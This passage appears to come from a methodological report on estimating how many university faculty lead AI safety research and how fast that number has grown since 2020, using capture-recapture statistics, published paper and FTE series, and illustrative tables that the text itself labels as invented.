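Fame has the same effect even if the compilers never see each other's lists. Suppose 50 well-known professors each have a 60% chance of appearing on each list, and 250 obscure ones each have a 10% chance. On average, each list would have 55 names, and about 20 would be on both. Chapman's formula would then give about 145, less than half the true total of 300, because most of the overlap comes from the 50 well-known professors.

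*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, signed by Gavin, openly relies on reputation. His only rule for including work was that he had heard of it and at least one person had recently been doing it. He did not look for academics who describe their research in other terms.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) includes a list of organisations that we can use to test whether this is a real problem. It has 13 active groups led by a single professor, and six of those professors (Steinhardt, David Krueger, He He, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Max Tegmark and Roman Yampolskiy) are on both faculty lists. If there were 190 people, all equally likely to be listed, only about 10% would be on both lists, so we would expect one or two of the 13. The chance of six or more would be around one in 1,000. This is strong evidence that the same prominent people tend to appear on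 multiple lists, and that 190 is too low an estimate of the population.

Differences between the lists' definitions have the opposite effect. When each list favours a group that the other mostly ignores, the overlap falls and the estimate rises. Only one of the 11 interpretability researchers in the 80,000 Hours table is on the institute's list, compared with 18 of the other 47 people in the table. None of the seven people on the institute's list from outside technical subjects is in the table, and removing them reduces the estimate by 20, to about 170. It would be better to estimate each subfield separately and add up the results, but 19 shared names are too few for that.

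Some faculty had almost no chance of being on either list, and the formula can't estimate how many. Neither list includes a professor at a Chinese university, although Concordia AI found 20 university groups in China. Most fairness researchers would not expect to be on either list, so the figure of 190 can't be used to estimate how many faculty meet the broad definition.

The lists should also describe the same population, but the copies used here are a year apart. An assistant professor who started in autumn 2026 could be on the institute's list but not in the earlier table. This lowers the overlap and raises the estimate, probably slightly.

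Matching errors have a larger effect. If we count only the 15 identical names as matches, instead of the correct 19, Chapman's formula gives about 239. The four missed matches inflate the estimate by nearly 50 people, although the number of names on each list hasn't changed.

Removing people who shouldn't be on the lists can lower or raise the estimate. Removing Samuel Albanie, Michael Hippke and Clark, who don't hold faculty posts at universities, and Samuel Bowman, who is on leave, lowers it to 185. Also excluding the ten members whose posts need checking would lower it to about 161. But removing only Bowman would raise the original estimate to 194, because he is on both lists and removing him shrinks the overlap.

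The interval of 135 to 246 covers only sampling error, which is how much the estimate would vary by chance if every assumption were true. The tests suggest that fame is the most serious problem, so the number of people who might reasonably be on such lists is more likely above 190 than below.

A compiler should determine who leads enough safety research to qualify before calculating the overlap. Suppose all 19 people on both lists pass a 20% cut-off, along with 23 of the 45 who are only on the institute's list and 20 of the 39 who are only in the table. Then 62 of the 103 listed people pass, or 60%, and applying that rate to the estimated total of 190 gives about 115. Recalculating the estimate using only the people who pass, 42 on the institute's list and 39 in the table, gives 85. The first figure is higher because it assumes that 60% of the people on neither list would also pass, whereas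 the second implies that only about a quarter of them would.

### Adding a third list

A third list lets the compiler measure the dependence between the first two, because the compiler can count how many people on the third list are on both of the others, only one of them, or neither.

Here is an invented example with a third list of 40 professors, drawn from publication records:

| | On both original lists | Institute's list only | 80,000 Hours table only | Neither |
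|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the third list | 8 | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Not on the third list | 11 | 37 | 33 | Unknown |

Among the 40, the odds ratio is (8 × 18) / (8 × 6) = 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the original lists were independent, and a higher ratio means that people on one list are more likely to be on the other. If the same ratio holds for everyone else, the unknown cell is 3 × (37 × 33) / 11 = 333. The estimated total is then 103 + 18 + 333 = 454, compared with 190 from two lists.

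The compiler still has to assume that the odds ratio is the same for people on and off the third list. If obscure professors are missing from all three lists, even 454 is too low. Reclassifying two people could also change the estimate by nearly 100. If 6 people instead of 8 were on all three lists, and 20 instead of 18 were on the third list alone, the odds ratio would fall to (6 × 20) / (8 × 6) = 2.5 and the total to about 358.

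The best third list would come from compilers who find people in a different way. Publication records are a good choice because a classifier can select papers without regard to fame, although this method favours professors with large groups. Award lists are more selective. The UK AI Security Institute received at least 800 applications from 466 institutions but funded only 60 projects, so its applicants would make a much better third list than its grantees. Publishing the names of rejected applicants would be unfair, but the institute could privately match its applicants to the public lists and release the four totals.

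### Reporting three nested totals

A count should give a total for each of the three definitions. Estimating each total separately can produce impossible results, such as a narrow total larger than the middle one. The compiler can avoid this by estimating how many people meet the narrow definition, how many more the middle definition adds and how many more the broad definition adds, then adding these up cumulatively to get the three totals.

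Suppose the three estimates are 90, 260 and 1,100, with standard errors of 15, 40 and 150. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the middle total is √(15² + 40²) ≈ 43, and that of the broad total is √(15² + 40² + 150²) ≈ 156. With these invented figures, the published table might look like this:

| Definition | Named and checked | Estimated total | 95% interval (sampling error only) | Total with doubtful cases all out or all in |
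|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 60 | 90 | 61–119 | 70–115 |
| Middle | 200 | 350 | 266–434 | 310–390 |
| Broad | 800 | 1,450 | 1,144–1,756 | 1,200–1,700 |

The number of named people is the most reliable figure because anyone can check it. Uncertainty about coding needs its own column because a larger sample won't remove it. If coders disagree about whether a jailbreak researcher's stated aim is to prevent catastrophe, only the narrow total changes. The broad row also needs its own sources, such as ethics conferences.

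Someone has to read the professors' papers before the two real lists can be used to fill in any row of this table. With four people removed, the lists currently contain 99 possible PIs. Capture-recapture suggests a total of about 185, with an interval of 130 to 240 that accounts only for sampling error.

### Checking somebody else's figure

- What does the figure count? Papers, research groups, full-time equivalents and all safety staff are not numbers of PIs.
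- Which definition of AI safety does it use, and how much of a professor's research has to qualify?
- On what date was each person in post, and what happened to people on leave at companies?
- Can readers see the names, or at least the source of each one?
- Did anyone check a random sample by hand, including some of the people the rules rejected?
- How many people did the compiler exclude for each reason?
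- If the total includes people nobody has named, how many are there, and which assumptions produced them?
- Could the sources have copied from each other, or do they all favour well-known people?
- Which countries and disciplines had almost no chance of appearing?
- Does the margin of error cover anything besides sampling?

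## How the definition changes measured growth since 2020

Measuring growth requires counting the same thing by the same rule on at least two dates. None of the published series counts faculty this way. They count papers, working time or names on a list, and their annual growth rates range from about 11% to over 100%.

### The published series

Compound annual rates put series of different lengths on the same footing:

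*annual growth = (last value / first value)^(1 / years) − 1*

The conference tracker has 26 safety papers in 2020 and 744 in 2025, a growth rate of (744 / 26)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 96% a year. Over the same period, all accepted papers at its three conferences rose from 3,669 to 12,249, or about 27% a year. Safety papers' share of the total rose from 0.7% to 6.1%, or about 54% a year. Silva used ten conferences, including some on language processing and ethics, and found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025.

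ETO reports that safety research under its broad definition grew 312% between 2018 and 2023, or about 33% a year (4.12^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.33). For 2019–2024, ETO gives growth by country, including 66% for articles with American authors. McAleese fitted a curve to his 2025 list of technical safety organisations and estimated growth of 21% a year in full-time equivalents. The table also includes two measures of self-identification, discussed later in this section.

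| Series | What it counts | Years | Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | Safety papers at ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 34 to 1,282 | 107% |
| Conference tracker | Safety papers at three conferences | 2020–2025 | 26 to 744 | 96% |
| Google Scholar tag | Profiles tagged "AI governance" | 2022–2025 | 45 to over 300 | Over 88% |
| ETO, world | Articles under a broad definition | 2018–2023 | Up 312% | 33% |
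| Future of Life Institute | Names on its faculty list | April 2024–November 2026 | 34 to 64 | 28% |
| McAleese, 2025 list | FTE at technical safety organisations | 2010–2025 | Fitted curve | 21% |
| ETO, United States | Articles with American authors | 2019–2024 | Up 66% | 11% |

Only the Future of Life Institute's list consists mainly of professors, and it records who joined rather than who leads safety research. The table also has no series under the narrow definition. McAleese's 2022 definition was close to it, but his 2025 list includes groups that work on jailbreaks and robustness, and most of the people on that list are not faculty.

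### How much of the gap comes from the years

The tracker uses a middle definition and ETO a broad one, but their growth rates of 96% and 33% a year also cover different periods. ETO's figure stops in 2023, and most of the tracker's growth came later. The tracker's safety papers rose from 26 to 101 between 2020 and 2023, or 57% a year, and from 101 to 744 between 2023 and 2025, or 171% a year. Ending both series in 2023 reduces the gap from 63 percentage points to 24, but the collections still differ in ways besides their definitions.

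McAleese's 21% annual rate understates growth since 2020 because it averages in ten slow years before then. The organisations on his list that were active in 2020 total about 154 full-time equivalents (FTE) at the sizes he gives them, and his total for 2025 is 620. That implies growth of 32% a year since 2020, which is very close to ETO's rate, although ETO's rate covers a different quantity and different years.

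The fastest growth rates start from small counts, so small errors in the first year change them a lot. The tracker counted 26 safety papers in 2020, which gives a growth rate of 96% a year. If it had missed ten papers that year, the rate would be 83%. If ten of the 26 were mistakes, the rate would be 116%. An error of ten papers in 2025 would make no visible difference, so when resources for checking a series are limited, most of them are best used on the earliest year.

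Growth figures for the final year can also mislead, because the data are incomplete. The tracker has 999 safety papers for 2026, 34% more than the 744 for 2025, but the 2026 count does not yet include NeurIPS and so covers two conferences instead of three. Safety's share of accepted papers is a better guide, and it rose from 6.1% to 8.3%. The *Mind the Gap!* collection is also incomplete for 2025, because it lacks that year's ICML and NeurIPS papers.

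### Why broad definitions show slower growth

A broad count combines a small, new body of research with a large, older one, so its annual growth rate is the average of their two rates, weighted by size. For example, a country might have 40 professors working on the safety of frontier models, growing 50% a year, and 400 working on general robustness, explainability and fairness, growing 10% a year. In the first year it would add 20 professors to the first group and 40 to the second, so the broad count would grow by 60 / 440 ≈ 14%.

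After five years there are about 304 frontier safety professors and 644 others. The broad count has grown from 440 to 948, an average of 17% a year, while the frontier part has grown 50% a year. The broad count's growth rate also rises, to about 20% in the fifth year, even though each part grows at a constant rate. A reader who saw only the broad total might look for an event that caused the acceleration. The broad count grew by a lower percentage than the frontier count but gained more people (508 against 264).

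Silva's data allow a rough version of this calculation with real papers. The three ethics conferences in the collection accepted 138 papers in 2020 and 459 in 2025, an increase of 27% a year. Adding those papers to Silva's safety papers gives 172 in 2020 and 1,741 in 2025, which lowers growth from 107% a year to 59%. These totals count a few safety papers at the ethics conferences twice. They also leave out ethics papers at the other seven conferences, which would enlarge the base and probably reduce the rate further.

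Older robustness research has grown slowly in some countries and shrunk in others. In ETO's data, which treats adversarial machine learning as a separate subject, articles on it with American authors fell 9% between 2019 and 2024 and those with German authors fell 13%, while those with Chinese authors rose 105%. These articles can't simply be subtracted from ETO's AI safety total, because many aren't included in it. China has 8,984 articles on adversarial machine learning but only 6,772 on AI safety, so at least 2,212 of its adversarial machine learning articles aren't counted as safety research.

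Location matters about as much as definition within ETO's data. ETO's figures for all AI research provide a comparison:

| Country | Safety articles, growth per year | All AI articles, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11% | 6% |
| United Kingdom | 17% | 8% |
| Germany | 19% | 7% |
| China | 36% | 17% |
| India | 74% | 26% |

Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all five countries, as it did in the tracker. But a broad count of faculty at American universities might grow only a third as fast as the same count in China, so adding or dropping countries from a count could look like a change in the field.

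In ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, safety articles grew 315% between 2017 and 2022, while ETO's *The state of global AI research* puts growth for all AI articles at 121%. Safety's share of AI research therefore almost doubled (4.15 / 2.21 ≈ 1.9). ETO also states that safety is about 2% of AI research, but this is probably an average over several years, which would not show the rise. ETO's country figures for 2019–2024 imply about 56,000 safety articles out of roughly 1.85 million on AI, or 3%.

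### Removing subfields from the tracker

Excluding a subfield can raise or lower measured growth, depending on whether the subfield was already large in 2020. The tracker's compilers report that adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022 and that interpretability overtook it in 2023. Removing robustness should therefore raise the growth rate, and removing interpretability probably lowers it.

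The compilers have published the classification of every paper, so anyone can calculate the exact rates. For illustration, suppose that 10 of the 26 papers from 2020 were on adversarial robustness and 4 on interpretability. Suppose also that in 2025 each subfield had the same share as in the tracker's eight-year total (13% and 28%):

| Papers counted | 2020 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
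| All safety papers | 26 | 744 | 96% |
| Without adversarial robustness | 16 | 649 | 110% |
| Without interpretability | 22 | 534 | 89% |
| Without either | 12 | 439 | 105% |

In this example, excluding both subfields removes 41% of the papers in 2025 but changes the growth rate by only nine percentage points. Including or excluding them affects the measured size of the field much more than its growth, at least under a definition that already leaves out general robustness and fairness.

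Limiting the subject to "frontier models" has a larger effect. In 2020, few researchers had access to a large language model. A professor who spent that year protecting image classifiers from attack, and now protects chatbots from jailbreaks, was already in the broad count but is new to the middle one. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that the number of articles on large language models grew 886% between 2019 and 2024, or 58% a year, and any count that ties safety to those models will include some of that growth.

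A compiler could instead define frontier models by date, as the most capable models of their year. Some research on the best image classifiers of 2018 would then qualify, so the starting count would be larger and measured growth would be slower. The fixed definition suits a funder who wants to know how many people understand language models, while the date-based one suits a historian of the field. Either is defensible if the compiler uses it for both 2020 and 2026.

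### Papers grow faster than people

The number of faculty who lead safety research has almost certainly not risen 29-fold since 2020, although the tracker's paper count has. The two quantities are connected by a simple identity:

*safety papers = PIs leading them × safety papers per PI*

If 20 PIs led the 26 papers in 2020 and each PI led four in 2025, 186 PIs would have led the 744 papers in 2025. The number of PIs would then have grown 56% a year, while the number of papers grew 96%. The PI figures are invented, and the calculation ignores papers led by companies. But groups have become more productive at these conferences, which accepted more than three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020.

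A cut-off can also overstate growth. Suppose 100 professors each devoted 15% of their papers to safety in 2020 and 25% in 2025. With a 20% cut-off, the count rises from 0 to 100, while the sum of their shares rises from 15 to 25, an increase of two-thirds. A growth rate based on a headcount should therefore appear next to one based on summed shares, because a large difference between them means that many people have just crossed the cut-off.

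The cut-off also determines how many people with only a passing interest are counted. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found 20,690 authors of safety and ethics papers, of whom 16,126, or 78%, had written only one. Most of these were presumably students and co-authors, but some will be professors. If the count included any professor with one safety paper in the past three years, it would add and drop many such people every year, and it would rise whenever more professors published a single paper on the subject.

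### Back-dated groups

McAleese estimated the field's past size by taking the organisations he knew of, assigning each a founding year and working backwards, rather than by counting the field every year. In 2022, he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from zero to its size at the time, and estimated that the number of technical researchers had risen about 28% a year since 2000. For the 2025 list, he gave each organisation its 2025 size in every year since it was founded. For example, Google DeepMind has 30 FTE on that list, so its figure for 2010 is also 30.

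This makes the early estimates too high and the growth rate too low. A commenter who was in the field in 2015 thought at most 30 people worked on existential risk from AI that year, whereas the model gave about 50. McAleese agreed that the figure was too high and blamed the constant sizes. Another commenter noticed that the estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 to over 100 between the two editions. McAleese attributed this to the new model and organisations he had added.

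Comparing the two editions directly is worse. His published technical estimate was 277 for 2022 and 620 for 2025, which suggests growth of 31% a year. Counting the organisations on the 2025 list that existed in 2022, at their 2025 sizes, gives about 406 for 2022 and growth of only 15% a year. Neither rate is reliable, because the higher one includes organisations he had previously missed and the lower one assumes that Anthropic's safety staff was as large in 2022 as in 2025.

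The problem is easier to see in the 13 active groups on the list that have one professor in charge. In 2025 they had 96 FTE. Six of them have founding years of 2020 or earlier. The table shows how the growth of these same groups depends on their assumed history:

| Assumption | FTE in 2020 | FTE in 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant size since the listed founding year | 44 | 96 | 17% |
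| Constant size, but Krueger's group starts in 2021 | 29 | 96 | 27% |
| Steady growth from zero since the listed year | 12.5 | 96 | 50% |
| Steady growth, with Steinhardt's group starting in 2019 and Krueger's in 2021 | 3.3 | 96 | 96% |

The alternative dates come from faculty appointments, which often disagree with the founding years:

| Professor | Founding year on the 2025 list | Joined the faculty |
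|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | 2016 | Berkeley, 2019 |
| David Krueger | 2016 | Cambridge, 2021 |
| Sharon Li | 2020 | Wisconsin–Madison, 2020 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2021 | MIT, 2021 |
| Samuel Bowman | 2022 | NYU, 2016 |
| Dawn Song | 2020 | Berkeley, 2007 |
| Max Tegmark | 2022 | MIT, 2004 |

Steinhardt and Krueger were doctoral students in 2016, so they can't have led faculty groups then. The later dates for Bowman, Song and Tegmark may be right, because all three held university posts before safety became a large part of their research. A professor should enter the series once she holds a university post and enough of her research qualifies.

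In 2022, McAleese called the founding years for Steinhardt, Krueger and Bowman rough guesses and said his model was fairly robust to them. That is reasonable for a total of about 200 people, but the table shows that it doesn't hold for a few professors. The year given for Bowman changed from 2020 to 2022 between the two editions.

Even with correct dates, a list compiled in 2025 is more likely to include groups that were still active then. It includes Bowman's group, which closed in 2024, but it may omit a professor who led safety research in 2020 and left for a company in 2021. Such omissions make the starting count too low and overstate growth. Holding sizes constant has the opposite effect, but the two errors may not cancel.

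### Changes in lists and tags

The Future of Life Institute listed 34 faculty members in April 2024. All 34 were still on the list in November 2026, along with 30 new names. One member's first name differs between the two copies of the list, so matching exact names would wrongly count one departure and one addition.

Some members probably left university posts during the 31 months. Albanie, for example, moved to a company but is still listed. If 5% of members left each year, about four of the original 34 would have gone. The list therefore counts everyone who has ever joined, so its total can only go up.

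Checking only the 2026 copy would create a different error. Removing Albanie, Bowman and Hippke from that copy alone leaves 61 names, up from 34 in the older copy, or growth of 25% a year. Removing them from both copies leaves 31 and 61, or 30% a year. Each person's status has to be checked for each date. Bowman was already on leave in April 2024 and Hippke's observatory was never a university, so those two names should be removed from both copies.

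The 30 new names also include professors who were already established. Zhijing Jin and Jindong Wang took up their first faculty posts after April 2024, but Elad Hazan and Philip Torr had been professors at Princeton and Oxford for about a decade before they joined the list. In September 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed 63 faculty members. The most recent addition, Fazl Barez of Oxford, became the sixty-fourth when the institute moved him from another heading on the same page, "AI Researchers". He had been listed there since at least April 2024.

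Google Scholar tags are harder to interpret. McAleese cited the rise in profiles tagged "AI governance" as evidence that the field had grown. It probably had, but the total counts students and civil servants the same as professors, and it also rises when someone who has written about technology policy for twenty years adds the tag. Checking the publication dates on a sample of 50 profiles would show how many of these people were already writing about AI governance in 2022.

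A list can also show a false decline when people stop updating it. AI Watch records 931 positions that began in 2021, 534 in 2023 and 32 in 2024. A real fall of 94% in one year would have been news, so it is much more likely that volunteers stopped entering new positions. Anyone using the database to measure a trend would have to leave out the years after upkeep lapsed.

Revisions to ETO's data can also look like changes in the field. The American share of safety articles was 40%, 30% and 21% in ETO's last three editions, so a growth rate should always come from a single edition. Even a single edition could overstate growth, because ETO's rules for labelling articles used publication year as one of the clues. If the classifier learned to associate the language of recent articles with safety, the data would show some growth even if the field had not grown.

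### Hires, converts, relabelling and departures

Five different events can change a count of safety faculty, and a total on its own doesn't distinguish them:

| Event | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| A university hires a safety researcher | Her first faculty post begins between the two counts |
| An established professor changes subject | His post is older, and his methods, problems and citations change |
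| A professor relabels her research | Safety vocabulary appears, while methods, data and citations stay the same |
| A compiler finds someone who was always there | His qualifying papers are older than the first count |
| A professor leaves for a company | Her university post ends and new papers carry the company's name |

Suppose a compiler lists 100 safety faculty in 2020 and 220 in 2025. Of the newcomers, 60 are hires, 50 have changed subject, 25 have relabelled their work and 20 were there all along. Meanwhile 35 people have left for companies:

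*100 + 60 + 50 + 25 + 20 − 35 = 220*

The published counts would rise from 100 to 220, or 17% a year. The 20 people whom the compiler missed belong in the 2020 count, which should be 120. The 25 who relabelled their research did the same work in both years, so they should be in both counts or in neither. Growth is 9% a year if they are included (145 to 220) and 10% if they are left out (120 to 195). Together, the missed and relabelled people make up 45 of the 120 apparently added, or more than a third.

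The total would not show the departures, which may be what a university or funder most needs to know about. A field that gained 110 professors and lost 35 has the same net growth as one that gained 75 and lost nobody, but it might benefit more from money to retain people than from new posts.

Appointment dates are the easiest evidence to collect, because most professors publish a CV. CSRankings keeps its faculty files in a public repository, and the history of those files shows roughly when volunteers added or removed each name. Old copies of departmental web pages can supply much of the missing information.

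Relabelling takes more work to detect. *Mind the Gap!* lists 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and scores each paper by the proportion of its matches that come from the safety list. As a starting point, the compiler of a faculty count could plot a professor's average score by year. If the score rises, she has changed her vocabulary, and the compiler can then compare her citations and datasets from before and after the change. Many people might need this check, since 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both lists.

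Sometimes a subject's label changes but the researchers working on it do not. Training models on human feedback began partly as alignment research and is now a standard step in building a chatbot. Counting every paper on the technique will show rapid growth in alignment research, but much of that growth will come from people who want a more popular product. Counting only papers whose stated aim is alignment will show less growth. The tracker assigns 457 papers to alignment training, and someone would have to read them to find out how many aim at alignment and how many at a more popular product.

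### A panel that could measure growth

A sound measurement would follow the same university departments over time, list every PI who holds a post in them on each date, and apply the same counting rule to every year. Following only the people who were professors in 2020 would take less work and would show who changed subject and who left, but it would omit new hires, which are one of the main ways the field grows.

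The compiler could choose 100 universities in several regions, including China, and count faculty in philosophy and law as well as computing on 1 November in 2020, 2023 and 2026. With a three-year publication window, the counts would use separate sets of papers, from 2018–2020, 2021–2023 and 2024–2026. Annual counts would be possible, but consecutive windows would share two of their three years, so sudden changes would look gradual. The last count will need rechecking in 2027, once databases have indexed the remaining papers.

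Coders should classify all the papers in one period, with the years mixed together and dates and venues hidden. If they code each year as it ends, their idea of safety will change over time as everyone else's does. Language models should also classify all the years together, so a compiler who updates a series with a newer model should rerun the old years too. Silva and the tracker's compilers each classified every year in one exercise, which is a strength of both series. Hiding dates won't fully work, because a paper that mentions GPT-4 can't come from 2020, but coders can at least record which papers' years they guessed.

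Evidence of stated aims should also date from when the research was done. A professor who became worried about catastrophe in 2024 may have rewritten her web page, making her 2020 research look as if it had been about catastrophe too. Papers avoid this problem because they don't change after publication, and archived web pages can be used instead of current ones.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

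| Definition | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 12 | 20 | 42 | 23% |
| Middle | 30 | 60 | 150 | 31% |
| Broad | 260 | 330 | 450 | 10% |

The middle count gains 120 people, and the panel would also show where they came from. If 55 of them were already in the broad count in 2020, almost half the growth under the middle definition came from robustness, explainability and fairness researchers who switched to studying frontier models. Three separate surveys could not show this because they would not track individuals.

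Following the same people also makes the estimated growth rate slightly more precise. Suppose a compiler codes only a sample of 3,000 faculty, and 60 qualify under the middle definition in 2020 and 150 in 2026, a growth rate of about 16% a year. With a separate sample for each year, the 95% interval would be roughly 11% to 22%. If nearly everyone in the sample is the same and 45 people qualify in both years, it narrows to about 12% to 21%, because the chance inclusion of those 45 affects both counts equally. Disagreements between coders would add further uncertainty. Even the wider interval, though, would be enough to distinguish 16% annual growth from the tracker's 96%.
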